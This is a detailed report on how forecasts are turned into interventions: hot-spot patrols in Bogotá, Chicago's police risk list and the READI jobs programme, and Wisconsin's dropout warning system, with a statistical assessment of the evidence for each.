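Bogotá has about 8 million people and 136,984 street segments, each a stretch of street between two intersections. From 2012 to 2015, 2 percent of the segments had all of the city's recorded murders and a quarter of its other reported crimes, but received only about 10 percent of patrol time. A new mayor promised to concentrate on the worst streets in his first 100 days. The national government refused his request for more police, so the city had to move existing patrols.

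The published conclusions are from Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*. The detailed figures that follow are from a January 2019 draft with the same title (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019).

The forecast was a simple one. Analysts ranked segments by past crime, and local commanders then removed about a third of the candidates and added others from their own knowledge. This left 1,919 segments, which the researchers randomly divided among four conditions for eight months:

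| Condition | Segments |
|---|---|
| Doubled patrols only | 681 |
| More city services only | 126 |
| Both | 75 |
| Neither | 1,037 |

Commanders told patrols to visit each chosen segment at least six extra times a day, for at least 15 minutes each time. Satellite tracking of the officers' handheld computers showed that patrol time on these segments rose from 92 to about 169 minutes a day. The officers worked in pairs, mostly on motorbikes, and carried out their usual duties, including talking to shopkeepers, checking people for outstanding warrants, and stopping and frisking those they found suspicious. Each patrol area had about 130 segments and at most two of them got extra time, so the others lost only about a minute a day each.

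The city services were weaker than planned. Of the 201 segments assigned to receive them, officials judged that 123 needed cleaning and 47 needed better lighting. Contractors cleaned 74 and improved the lights on 41, but removed no graffiti. Residents of these segments were hardly more likely than others to notice better services, and photographs from before and after looked much the same. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what a thorough clean-up could do, though it is a fair test of ordinary patrols.

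### Separating displacement from chance

In a small trial, researchers can compare treated places with untreated ones and check whether crime moved to the surrounding streets. In Bogotá, many untreated street segments were close to treated ones. If thieves moved to those segments, crime would rise there while falling on the treated ones, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

The researchers sorted the untreated segments into three bands: less than 250 metres from a treated segment, 250 to 500 metres, and farther away. They had decided in advance to merge the two outer bands if crime in them did not differ significantly, and it did not. The segments beyond 250 metres then served as the controls. Leaving out adjustments for past crime and police station, the model for the number of crimes on a segment is

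crimes = β₁P + β₂M + λ₁Sₚ + λ₂Sₘ + error

P is 1 if the segment got patrols and M is 1 if it got municipal services; otherwise they are 0. Sₚ and Sₘ are 1 if the segment was within 250 metres of another that got patrols or municipal services, respectively. The β terms are the direct effects and the λ terms are the *spillovers*, the effects on nearby streets. A positive λ means displacement and a negative one means diffusion. The researchers added tens of thousands of segments that were never candidates for treatment to estimate the spillovers more precisely.

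Random assignment alone does not make this comparison fair. A segment in the crowded centre has many candidates for treatment around it, so it will nearly always end up close to a treated one. The centre also has more crime, which a simple comparison could mistake for displacement. The researchers therefore weighted each segment by one divided by its chance of ending up in its condition. A segment with a 90 percent chance of being within 250 metres of a patrolled one and a 10 percent chance of being a control would count 1.1 times in the first case and 10 times in the second.

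The same crowding makes ordinary significance tests too confident. Neighbouring segments tend to fall into the same band together, so thousands of them behave more like dozens of clusters, with no fixed boundaries that a standard correction could use. The researchers used *randomisation inference* instead:

1. Assume that the responses had no effect on any street, so that every crime would have happened wherever the patrols went.
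2. Repeat the random assignment thousands of times on a computer, following the original rules.
3. Each time, sort the segments into bands again and calculate the "effect" that this imaginary assignment would have shown.
4. Check how often chance alone produces an effect as large as the one in the real experiment. That share is the p-value.

When the researchers ignored the weights and used conventional tests, displacement looked much larger and highly statistically significant. The simulations showed that their method was slightly biased, because the imaginary effects did not average zero, so the researchers corrected their estimates.

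### Crime on the treated streets

Control segments averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. Patrols reduced this by an estimated 0.098, or 13 percent, and city services by 0.133, or 18 percent. Chance alone would produce effects of these sizes fairly often (p = 0.39 and 0.19). The patrols added about 77 minutes a day, so if the estimate is right, police prevented one reported crime for roughly every 3,000 hours of extra patrol. Official records capture only about a fifth of all crimes, so the true return was probably better, but still modest.

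Arrests and seizures of drugs or guns did not rise on the patrolled streets, so any effect must have come from deterring offenders or moving them, not from locking them up.

The 75 segments that got both responses seem to have done much better. In the 2019 draft, reported crime there was 57 percent lower than on control segments. *Hotspot interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2018), a report to one of the study's funders, gives a reduction of 45.6 percent, as does the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix in its summary of the published article. Perhaps patrols and repairs reinforce each other. But by chance these segments had more crime than the others beforehand, and in the 2019 draft the reduction is not statistically significant without adjustments for such differences. Even a 57 percent reduction amounts to only about 32 crimes across all 75 segments. The result is weak evidence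 that the combination works, though it is a good reason to test it on more streets.

### Crime on the streets nearby

To estimate the effect on the whole city, the researchers multiplied each effect by the number of segments it applied to.

| Effect | Change per segment | Segments | Total crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols, on patrolled segments | −0.098 | 756 | −74 |
| Services, on serviced segments | −0.133 | 201 | −27 |
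| Patrols, within 250 metres | +0.017 | 52,095 | +872 |
| Services, within 250 metres | +0.002 | 21,286 | +42 |
| Net change | | | +813 |

On these figures, the programme prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets while about 900 more occurred nearby, a net increase of about 2 percent in the city's reported crime. The 95 percent interval runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more, so the experiment does not show that crime rose.

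The increase is also so large that it is hard to explain as displacement. About nine crimes would have appeared nearby for each one that disappeared from a treated street. Offenders who change location would not normally commit nine times as many crimes, so much of the increase is probably chance. The p-value for the patrol spillover is 0.11, and the estimate varies with the method. When Blattman and colleagues counted the treated segments nearby instead of only checking whether there were any, the estimate became slightly negative. When they assumed that the spillover faded gradually with distance, the estimate was positive but further from statistical significance.

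The experiment also could not have detected displacement of a more plausible size. Although it was the largest of its kind, it was too small to distinguish complete displacement from none. If all of the roughly 100 prevented crimes had moved to the segments near patrols, each segment would have had 0.002 more crimes. The researchers calculated that the smallest spillover they could reliably detect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is about 0.015 crimes per segment, or about 760 crimes in total.

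In the published article, Blattman and colleagues conclude that they can rule out a citywide reduction in crime of more than 2 percent, a slightly tighter limit than the 2 to 3 percent in the 2019 draft. But the treated segments had little of the city's crime. At the control segments' rate, all 882 would have had about 655 of the city's roughly 40,000 crimes. Ending all crime on those streets without displacing any would therefore have reduced the city's total by only about 1.6 percent, so the limit shows little about whether patrols prevent crime where they go. It is more useful as evidence against a large diffusion of benefits, since a fall of much more than 5 percent on the streets near patrols would have exceeded it.

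### Theft and violence

The pattern differed between types of crime. The table shows the 2019 draft's estimates for the whole city, combining the treated streets with those nearby.

| Type of crime | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults (included above) | −60 | −176 to +56 |

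None of these changes is statistically significant. The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is somewhat stronger (p = 0.07). On the patrolled segments themselves, violent crime was about a quarter lower than on the controls (p = 0.05), while property crime was 7 percent lower. The result for violent crime weakens when the researchers model spillovers in other ways.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that patrols displace crimes of calculation but prevent crimes of passion. A phone thief can steal three streets away, but if a patrol separates two drunk men outside a bar, they may go home. The mayor's office attributed 81 percent of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights, 12 percent to contract killings and 5 percent to robberies. Many killings in Bogotá could therefore be the kind that patrols prevent.

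The claim about the most serious crimes weakened over time. The October 2017 draft and the 2018 report gave an 8 percent fall in homicides and sexual assaults. The 2019 draft gave 5 percent in its abstract, and 4 percent and 1 percent elsewhere. The published article's abstract does not mention the fall, although Tobón still cited 5 percent when he spoke to Méndez Beck.

A count of all crimes gives a murder the same weight as a stolen phone. If the 2019 figures were correct, Bogotá would have had about 16 more property crimes for each homicide or sexual assault it avoided. Many mayors would accept that exchange, and a utility function that reflected their preference would favour the patrols even though total crime had risen. But the intervals are so wide that a mayor could not be sure of getting that exchange.

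### Why Bogotá and the reviews disagree

The disagreement is partly about statistical power. The median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 treated places per tactic, too few to detect even quite large spillovers in either direction. Pooling the studies helps only if their reported uncertainty is correct. Blattman and colleagues found that eight of the 13 spillover estimates in a 2014 review had p-values below 0.001. They consider such precision improbable for small studies, since their own experiment never achieved it. This is a good reason to doubt the precision of the reviews' results, but it does not show that their average estimate has the wrong sign.

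The two sets of results are also closer than they seem. In that review, the American average for spillover from intensive policing was a fall of 0.104 standard deviations. This is just inside Bogotá's 90 percent interval, which runs from a fall of 0.110 to a rise of 0.124 for an index that combines crime with residents' sense of danger.

Earlier researchers may also have missed displacement because they looked too close to the hot spots. They usually counted crime within one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres, and sometimes only after the extra policing had ended. But a similar experiment in Medellín, Colombia's second city, counts against this explanation. Collazos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, randomly assigned 384 of 967 hot spots to six months of extra patrols and looked for spillovers up to 250 metres away. They found no displacement.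 Car thefts also fell at nearby hot spots, and the researchers estimate that they fell by about 11 percent across the city.

The Medellín results also fit poorly with the distinction between calculated crimes and crimes of passion, because stealing a car usually takes some planning. Collazos and colleagues tested many outcomes and acknowledge that a standard correction for doing so would make most of their estimates non-significant, so the fall in car thefts may be due to chance. A simple theory of calculating thieves would not predict that fall, but Tobón's version allows for it. He expects little displacement of planned crimes if the profitable targets are concentrated in a few places and cannot move, or if a higher risk of arrest persuades many offenders to give up.

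The size of the treated places may also affect whether crime moves. Bogotá treated single street segments, at most two in each patrol area, so offenders always had an untreated street close by. The hot spots in Jacksonville averaged about ten football fields in area, so a thief there would have had to go farther to avoid the police. Blattman and colleagues did not vary the size of the treated area in their experiment, but they propose testing whether treating clusters of neighbouring streets reduces displacement.

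The Bogotá experiment also did not vary the total number of police. Other research has found that cities with more officers tend to have less crime, perhaps because the risk of arrest rises on every street at once. Studies of round-the-clock police guards in parts of London and Buenos Aires found no displacement of crime. Those guards were a much stronger response than Bogotá's extra 77 minutes of patrol a day, but the cities and circumstances also differed.

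### Does displacement depend on the response?

Bogotá offers the most direct comparison of patrols and services, because the city randomly assigned both among similar streets in the same year. The estimated spillover was an increase of 0.017 crimes per street segment for patrols and 0.002 for services. This is consistent with services displacing less crime than patrols, but both estimates are also compatible with no spillover. When the researchers assumed that spillovers faded with distance, crime appeared to fall near the serviced streets, and the estimated fall in property crime was close to or just within the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other methods suggested an increase instead. The comparison is weak evidence at most, because crews did so little work on many of the streets.

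The Jacksonville experiment does not show which response moves more crime, because its emergency calls and crime records were inconsistent on whether violence had risen nearby. The counts in Philadelphia's software experiment were too small to tell.

Comparing Bogotá with the American reviews cannot show how the choice of response affects whether crime moves, because the cities, crimes, police forces and distances over which researchers looked for displaced crime also differ. Comparing theft with violence within Bogotá cannot show this either, because the response was the same for both. Bogotá and Medellín used much the same response, with patrols from the same national police force, but got different results in the areas near the patrols. If that difference is real, it must come from something other than the tactic, such as Medellín's powerful organised gangs.

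Changing the response may at least affect which crimes a city prevents. In another randomised trial in Bogotá, which Blattman and colleagues cite, information campaigns publicised how many arrests police had made at particular places. Reports of planned crimes fell there, but reports of crimes of passion did not. The patrols seem to have shown the opposite pattern, with a larger estimated fall in violence than in theft. Someone deciding whether to steal may consider the published arrest figures, but a police officer is more likely to stop someone who is already fighting.

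## A police list and a jobs programme in Chicago

Much of the harm from a mistaken forecast about a named person falls on that person, whereas a patrol prompted by a forecast about a place affects whoever is there. In Chicago, forecasts about people have been used in two very different ways. In 2013 the police department gave district commanders a list of 426 people at high estimated risk of gun violence and left them to decide what to do about it. From 2017, community organisations used a related forecast to offer men a job and therapy, and the police received no information about which men it had identified.

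Officers had more contact with the people on the police list, but the list had no detectable effect on whether those people were shot. The jobs programme did not significantly reduce its main measure of violence either, but it may have reduced shootings, particularly among men whom outreach workers had recommended.

### 426 names and few instructions

The Chicago police developed the Strategic Subjects List with researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes its first version, which estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two numbers. The first was how many of the person's co-arrestees, the people arrested together with them, later became homicide victims. The second was how many of the co-arrestees' own co-arrestees did. For people with many such links, the estimated risk was thousands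 of times the general public's. The developers considered figures that high unreliable and capped them at "500+".

The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. A central police unit then reviewed the names using its own intelligence and left some high scorers off, so the 426 people on the final list were not strictly the highest scorers.

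District commanders received the list in late March 2013. Headquarters told them to act on it and said they would have to account for their actions at COMPSTAT, the regular meetings where commanders answer for crime in their districts. Headquarters suggested using the department's existing gang-violence programmes where possible, but did not specify what officers should do with a person on the list.

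RAND's researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and observed 48 COMPSTAT presentations. Nobody mentioned the list in about two-thirds of these, and senior officers discussed it and gave guidance in fewer than one in five. Although the list was based on a forecast of who would be killed rather than who would kill, one suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences, because they were released immediately, and to look for ways to detain them for longer.

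In seven districts, commanders sent officers to contact the listed people, usually at home. In ten, they gave officers the names and asked them to contact any listed person they noticed, especially one acting suspiciously. The other five did some of both. Only one district had a formal preventive programme, in which the commander or a deputy visited listed people or their families with someone from a non-profit that coordinates services for former offenders. The programme covered less than 5 percent of the list. Saunders and colleagues came to doubt that the pilot counted as a prevention strategy.

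### More arrests for shootings

The department would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. They gave each of them a weight:

w = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the estimated probability that someone with that person's age, arrest record, network and risk score would be on the list. A person with a 50 percent probability counts as one person, and a person with a 1 percent probability counts as about a hundredth of one. The weighted group closely resembled the people on the list in most respects, but it provided only as much statistical information as 273 people would. Its average risk score was still lower (209, against 269 for people on the list), so the researchers also adjusted for risk score in a regression.

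| Outcome in the following year | Likelihood for listed people relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The list had no detectable effect on victimisation. Monthly homicides across the city fell by about four after April 2013, but they were already declining. When the researchers tested each of the six previous months as a false start date for the list, they found a larger fall every time.

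The rise in shooting arrests is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. If the groups are the same size, that ratio is less than two, so the figure of 2.88 depends partly on the regression adjustment. The researchers also tested a fifth outcome that combined the other four, and the simplest correction for five tests would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

If the increase is real, there are several possible explanations. Saunders and colleagues favour the one that fits what the police told them, which is that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. Officers were more likely to record contacts with listed people than with similar unlisted people, but this extra contact did not account for the arrests, which fits with detectives using the list for leads. If they did, the list may have helped to solve shootings. But the researchers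 counted arrests, not convictions, so their results cannot show whether the police had the right people.

The central unit's choices are another possible explanation. If it used its intelligence to favour people it already suspected of violence, those people would have been more likely to be arrested even without a list. The matching could not correct for this, because the researchers never saw the intelligence. Police attention may also have provoked more shootings. The researchers found no sign of this, but they had the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests.

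The forecast itself did better than chance. Three of the 426 people on the list (0.7 percent) became homicide victims within a year. That was about twice the rate among others with a link to a victim and 233 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. But even if the police had protected everyone on the list perfectly, they would have prevented fewer than 1 percent of the city's 405 homicides that year.

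### One score, many uses

When the evaluation came out in 2016, the police replied that they were already using Version 5 of the model. The developers reported that a later version was much more accurate, with 29 percent of the 400 people it ranked highest involved in gun violence within 18 months. But better forecasts would not have answered the main criticism, that officers had no clear instructions for using them. The department's critics also overlooked the difference between the forecast and the response. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, later referred to the department's predictive databases and "a study showing them ineffective". Saunders and colleagues had evaluated what happened when the police used the first list, not whether the model was valid.

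The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that neither the department nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 to 5. By July 2018 the programme had grown from 426 people to 399,412. The model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not they had been convicted, but it did not score gunshot victims with no arrests.

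The later scores estimated the risk of being a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. The police and other agencies could use them for quite different purposes:

| Use | Who acted | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Custom notifications | Police | A connection to social services, but possibly harsher charges after a later arrest |
| Repeat-offender programme | Police and prosecutors | Enhanced prosecution, aimed at detention and conviction |
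| Gang strategy | Police | Operations against chosen gang members and their associates |
| Programme for people in custody | Sheriff's office | Voluntary help with anger and conflict |
| Arrest reports | Anyone who read them | Nothing specified |

The same score could count towards a referral to services or a tougher prosecution, though in some of these decisions it was only one of several factors. Several senior officers believed the department used the scores only for custom notifications. One district commander thought about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or their associates, although only 16.3 percent were confirmed gang members in police records.

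Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and nobody monitored how officers used them. Senior technical staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the department had been sharing scores with the sheriff's office, and sometimes with the mayor's office and prosecutors. None of these agencies received guidelines for using the scores. The public knew little about the list until 2017, when the department released a version after the *Chicago Sun-Times* sued, according to the newspaper's report in the AI Incident Database.

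The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. They had used the model for years without obtaining a copy of the algorithm from the university, and had no plan for running it themselves. Custom notifications continued without the scores.

### A forecast that went to community organisations

READI Chicago, short for the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, began in 2017 after a sharp rise in the city's homicides. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty charity, ran it with local organisations in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, report a randomised trial of 2,456 men who entered the study by one of three routes:

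- **Algorithm:** a model used police records to estimate a man's chance of being the victim of a violent gun crime, or of being arrested for one, in the next 18 months.
- **Outreach:** local outreach workers recommended men they considered to be at the highest risk.
- **Re-entry:** staff identified men who were leaving jail or prison or were on parole.

The forecast used police data. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) explain in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* that community organisations received publicly available information about the men the algorithm picked, but law enforcement received no information about them. The men could refuse the programme's offer.

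A lottery decided which half of the men would get an offer. Outreach workers then had to find them and win their trust, which could take months. Those who joined could work up to 29.5 hours a week for 18 months, at first in jobs such as cleaning parks or packing meals for food pantries. They started at the minimum wage and could move up to better-paid work. Three mornings a week, they attended sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy, where they practised noticing the automatic thoughts that can turn an argument into a shooting, and responding differently. They received a $25 gift card for each session.

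About 55 percent of the men offered a place started the programme. The share was 78 percent among men from the outreach route, 60 percent among those from the re-entry route and 37 percent among those picked by the algorithm, partly because outreach workers could not find many of the men the algorithm had picked.

Men from all three routes were in great danger. Over the next 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men, 52 times the city's average rate. Men from the algorithm route had a higher predicted risk of involvement in gun violence than men from the outreach route (14 percent against 9), but in the control group their actual rates did not differ significantly. The outreach workers evidently knew about dangers that did not appear in police records.

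### What the trial found

Before seeing any results, the researchers chose one main outcome, an index that gave equal weight to three measures: shooting and homicide victimisations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violent crimes. Being offered a place lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations. Of the men offered a place, 55 percent took part, so the estimated reduction from participating is 0.027 ÷ 0.55, or 0.049 standard deviations. Neither estimate is statistically significant (p = 0.26).

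The three measures did not all move in the same direction:

| Outcome over 20 months | Change per 100 participants | Relative change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −2.2 | −65% | 0.13 |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | −1.3 | −12% | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violent crimes | +0.6 | +11% | 0.7 |

The fall in shooting and homicide arrests had a p-value of 0.05 before adjustment. As in Jacksonville, testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, here to 14 percent if the three tests are independent (1 − 0.95³ = 0.14). The researchers therefore used resampled data to estimate how often the best of the three results would look this good by chance, which raised the p-value to 0.13.

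The researchers had planned to count shooting arrests together with arrests for other serious violence, but separated the two after seeing how much gun violence there was among the men in the study. The change hardly affects the index and is easy to justify, since the programme was meant to prevent shootings. But the most striking figure in the table comes from this unplanned split, and it reflects a difference of only about 15 arrests among roughly 675 participants.

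Arrests are a poor measure of shootings, because in Chicago in 2016 police made an arrest in only 5 percent of non-fatal shootings. Officers who use a list to find suspects may also arrest more of the people on it even if those people commit no more shootings than before. READI gave officers no names, so a fall in arrests among its participants is more likely to reflect a fall in shootings.

### Outreach workers and the algorithm together

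The results were better among men whom outreach workers had recommended. Among them, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent (adjusted p = 0.03) and victimisations by 43 percent (adjusted p = 0.08). *READI Chicago* (2023), a policy brief from the UChicago Crime Lab, puts this at 3.3 fewer arrests and 5.6 fewer victimisations per 100 participants. The brief calls both results statistically significant, although the fall in victimisations is significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. The researchers had planned to compare the routes into the programme, and the difference between them was significant (p = 0.03).

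Bhatt and colleagues then compared men from each route according to their predicted risk. Only outreach referrals whose predicted risk was above the study median became less violent. About 75 percent of outreach referrals had a lower predicted risk or too little recent police contact to have a score, and the estimated effect on them was close to zero. Men from the algorithm route with equally high scores did not show a similar improvement.

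A high baseline risk was therefore not enough to identify the men who would benefit, because risk is different from treatment effect. An outreach worker's recommendation was not enough either. Outreach workers said they looked for men who were "ready" for the programme, but this seems to have been a better predictor of who would join than of who would change. The men who responded best did not consistently work more hours than the others.

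Perhaps the programme could prevent much violence only among high-risk men, and outreach workers could tell which of them were open to help. If so, a city should ask outreach workers for names and use the algorithm to choose among them. But outreach workers already knew the lower-risk men in the control group and may have found them other help, which would hide any benefit of READI. Or they may have had better relationships with the men they recommended, in which case the programme should do more to build trust with the men the algorithm finds. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because the groups are too small for firm conclusions.

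### Costs, benefits and what happened next

The main index counts a robbery arrest as heavily as a homicide arrest. In a separate planned analysis, Bhatt and colleagues weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. On this measure, READI reduced harm by $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, about half of the total, and both the low and high estimates are statistically significant. The programme cost about $52,000 per participant, not counting wages, which the researchers treat as a transfer to the men. The benefits were therefore 3.5 to 17.6 times the cost, which the researchers round to 4 and 18.

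The lower estimate includes only crimes that appear in the data. The higher one uses larger values for each crime and also allows for crimes that did not lead to an arrest, by dividing the number of arrests by the share of crimes for which police make one. At Chicago's 2016 rate of 26 percent for homicides, one homicide arrest would count as nearly four homicides. Much of the estimated benefit therefore depends on a small number of arrests for the most serious crimes.

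Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, a summary by a foundation that helped fund the research, emphasises that the trial found no significant effect on serious violent crime overall. Bhatt and colleagues agree that the result does not establish that READI works, but argue that officials must choose between imperfectly tested options and should consider how much is at stake. Both positions are reasonable. The evidence justifies running the programme again with another randomised trial, but not expanding it without one.

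The pandemic stopped recruitment in March 2020, before the trial reached its target of 3,000 men. That July, Heartland shortened the programme to 12 months and moved more of the therapy to the beginning. In February 2024, ABC7 Chicago's *Possible Heartland Alliance split could leave migrants, unhoused without support* reported that Heartland was in financial difficulty and might break up. The researchers had planned to follow the men for 40 months. As of July 2026, the UChicago Crime Lab's project summary, *Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) Chicago*, still described the study as active but listed no 40-month results. Peace For DC's *Heal DC* describes a programme in Washington modelled partly on READI.

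*Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the Crime Lab's most recent publication on the programme, uses interviews to explore that question. It states that large evaluations of programmes such as READI "have demonstrated the efficacy of such interventions", a stronger claim than the trial supports. Of the 106 interviews in 2022, 78 were with men from North Lawndale, the one READI site where the trial's estimate pointed towards an increase in serious violence, so the interviews may be a poor guide to what helped elsewhere.

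### The cost of naming the wrong person

Heller and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, argue in general for using such forecasts to offer services rather than to direct the police. They trained a model on Chicago police records to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months, and tested it on 327,181 people with recent police contact. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 were shot, or 16.6 percent. That is 106 times the rate for the whole city, which makes the model remarkably accurate for such a rare event, but 417 of the 500 were not shot.

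They use these figures to calculate how much a city could spend on each person and still break even if a programme halved the risk. They put the social cost of one shooting at $2.3 million.

1. The 83 shootings cost 83 × $2.3 million = $190.9 million.
2. Halving the risk would save $95.45 million.
3. Divided among 500 people, that is $190,900 each.

This calculation, 0.166 × 0.5 × $2.3 million, is the action threshold from decision theory, solved for cost instead of risk. Only the 0.166 comes from the forecast; the 0.5 assumes that the programme halves the risk. If a programme cut victimisation by 12 percent, READI's uncertain estimate for all participants, the break-even cost would be about $46,000, slightly less than READI cost. The calculation leaves out any shootings that the participants would have committed.

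The calculation also leaves out any harm the intervention does to people who would never have been shot. A programme that halved the risk for these 500 people would prevent about 41 shootings and reach 417 people who were not going to be shot, or ten for each shooting prevented. If the programme offers jobs, those ten places might have done more good elsewhere, though the men may still have gained from them. If the programme is police surveillance, officers have watched or questioned those ten people. Saunders and colleagues likewise argue that false positives matter little when the response is benign and cheap but can become a huge problem when it is invasive.

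A forecast of who will be shot does not identify future offenders, so the criminologist Richard Berk's argument that missing a future offender is likely to do more harm than wrongly flagging someone does not directly apply to it. Some people at high risk of being shot are dangerous to others, and some are in danger because of who they know. Heller and colleagues could not measure how far the two groups overlap, because most shootings never lead to an arrest. They also decided against predicting arrests for shootings, because with so many arrests missing, the predictions might reflect who the police tend to arrest. Gunshot injuries are much better recorded, because nearly all victims seek medical care and Illinois requires health workers to report the injuries.

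READI's own model did combine victims with people arrested for gun crimes. This matters less for an offer of work and therapy, which could suit a likely victim as well as a likely shooter, than for a police visit, where the officer needs to know which of the two they are visiting.

The errors would also fall unevenly. The model's estimates were about right on average for Black, white and Hispanic people, but the people with the highest scores were overwhelmingly Black men, many of them young. If the police acted on those scores, most of the people they wrongly targeted would come from a group that already has more police contact than others. A service programme that relied on the scores alone would leave out many people at risk, because a third of the city's shooting victims had too little police contact to receive a score. The highest-risk group also included almost no women.

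Services can do harm too. Heller and colleagues warn that an offer based on a prediction could stigmatise or even endanger someone. READI brought together men from rival groups, and its staff dealt with frequent fights and occasional gun violence at its sites. But men could turn READI down, a choice the people on the police list did not have.

### How far the two programmes can be compared

The evidence does not allow a direct enough comparison to conclude that police used a forecast badly and community organisations used it well.

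| | Strategic Subjects List, first version | READI |
|---|---|---|
| When | 2013–2014 | 2017–2021 |
| Whom it covered | 426 people across the city | 2,456 men linked to five neighbourhoods, half with an offer |
| How it found them | Arrest links to homicide victims, then police review | A broader model, outreach workers, or jail, prison and parole staff |
| Response | Mostly brief police contact | Up to 18 months of work and therapy |
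| Evidence | Matched comparison | Randomised trial |
| Main result | No change in victimisation, more shooting arrests | No significant change in serious violence |

Nobody randomly assigned people to one programme or the other, so any of these differences could explain the results. Money is an obvious one, since READI spent tens of thousands of dollars on each participant, while most people on the police list got at most some extra attention from officers. A cheap service programme might have done worse than READI, and the police might have done better than the list with a well-funded programme and a clear plan.

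The men READI's algorithm picked are the closest parallel to the people on the police list, because a model chose both groups from police records. READI had no statistically significant effect on these men. So few of them joined that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit, but it does not show that a computer-generated list becomes effective when a job offer replaces police visits. The best results came from men outreach workers already knew, and the police pilot had no equivalent group.

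The case for keeping such forecasts from the police therefore depends more on how each programme affects people who would never have been shot than on which one reduced violence. Neither study measured those effects. To compare the responses directly, a city would have to randomly assign people with similar forecasts to a police visit, an offer of services, or neither, and then record what happened to everyone, including those who were never going to be involved in a shooting.

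## Warnings in schools and hospitals

Schools normally identify students who may not graduate, and hospitals detect failing kidneys, in order to help. People flagged by mistake usually face less harm than those on a police list, so the main question is whether help arrives and works. Wisconsin flagged students at risk of not graduating for about a decade. Its forecasts ranked students well, but researchers could not establish that a flag made a student more likely to graduate. A team based at Yale tested automated hospital alerts for kidney injury that were almost always correct. None of the three kinds of message it sent to doctors significantly improved the main outcome, and one may have increased deaths at two hospitals.

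### A coloured mark beside each name

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. The system estimated the chance that each student in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, would finish high school on time (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*). Its models used more than 40 features describing the student (such as test scores, absences, disciplinary record, race and family income), the school and the district. The department trained new models every year on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it knew.

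Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that each school got a list of its students twice a year, with a green, yellow or red mark beside each name for low, moderate or high risk. About 11 percent of students were marked red and 6 percent yellow. Counsellors mainly used the marks to decide which students to look at first when a new group entered ninth grade.

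The department advised schools to start with students marked red but did not require it. It also published a guide and organised training. But Liu and colleagues report that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. A red mark could lead to tutoring, counselling or nothing, depending on the school. The system ran until 2023.

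The forecast ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80 when Perdomo and colleagues checked it on about 215,000 students. Nearly 97 percent of green students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of yellow students. Just under 70 percent of red students also graduated on time, though some may have done so because the red mark brought them help.

The predicted probabilities of graduating were too low, especially for white students. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated at a rate of 80 percent, as did non-white students with a score of about 0.6. A school that worked through the list from the lowest score up would have reached these white students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

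The mark may also have affected students directly. The Markup (2023), a news organisation that investigated the system, spoke to Kennise Perry, a former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. She said that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance". Nobody measured whether a red mark lowered teachers' expectations.

### Students just above and below the cut-off

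To find out whether a red mark helped students graduate, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the line between red and yellow. DEWS calculated a range of about 0.03 on either side of each student's estimated chance of graduating. It marked the student red if the whole range was below 0.785, green if the whole range was above it, and yellow otherwise. A student with an estimate of 0.754 was therefore marked red and one with 0.756 yellow, although the two are practically alike. If students just on the red side graduate more often, the mark is the likely reason.

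This method is called *regression discontinuity*. It estimates

τ = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | score at the cut-off]

where Y is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 otherwise. From 1,888 students very close to the cut-off, the researchers estimate that a red mark instead of a yellow one raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6. For a yellow mark instead of a green one, the estimate is 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

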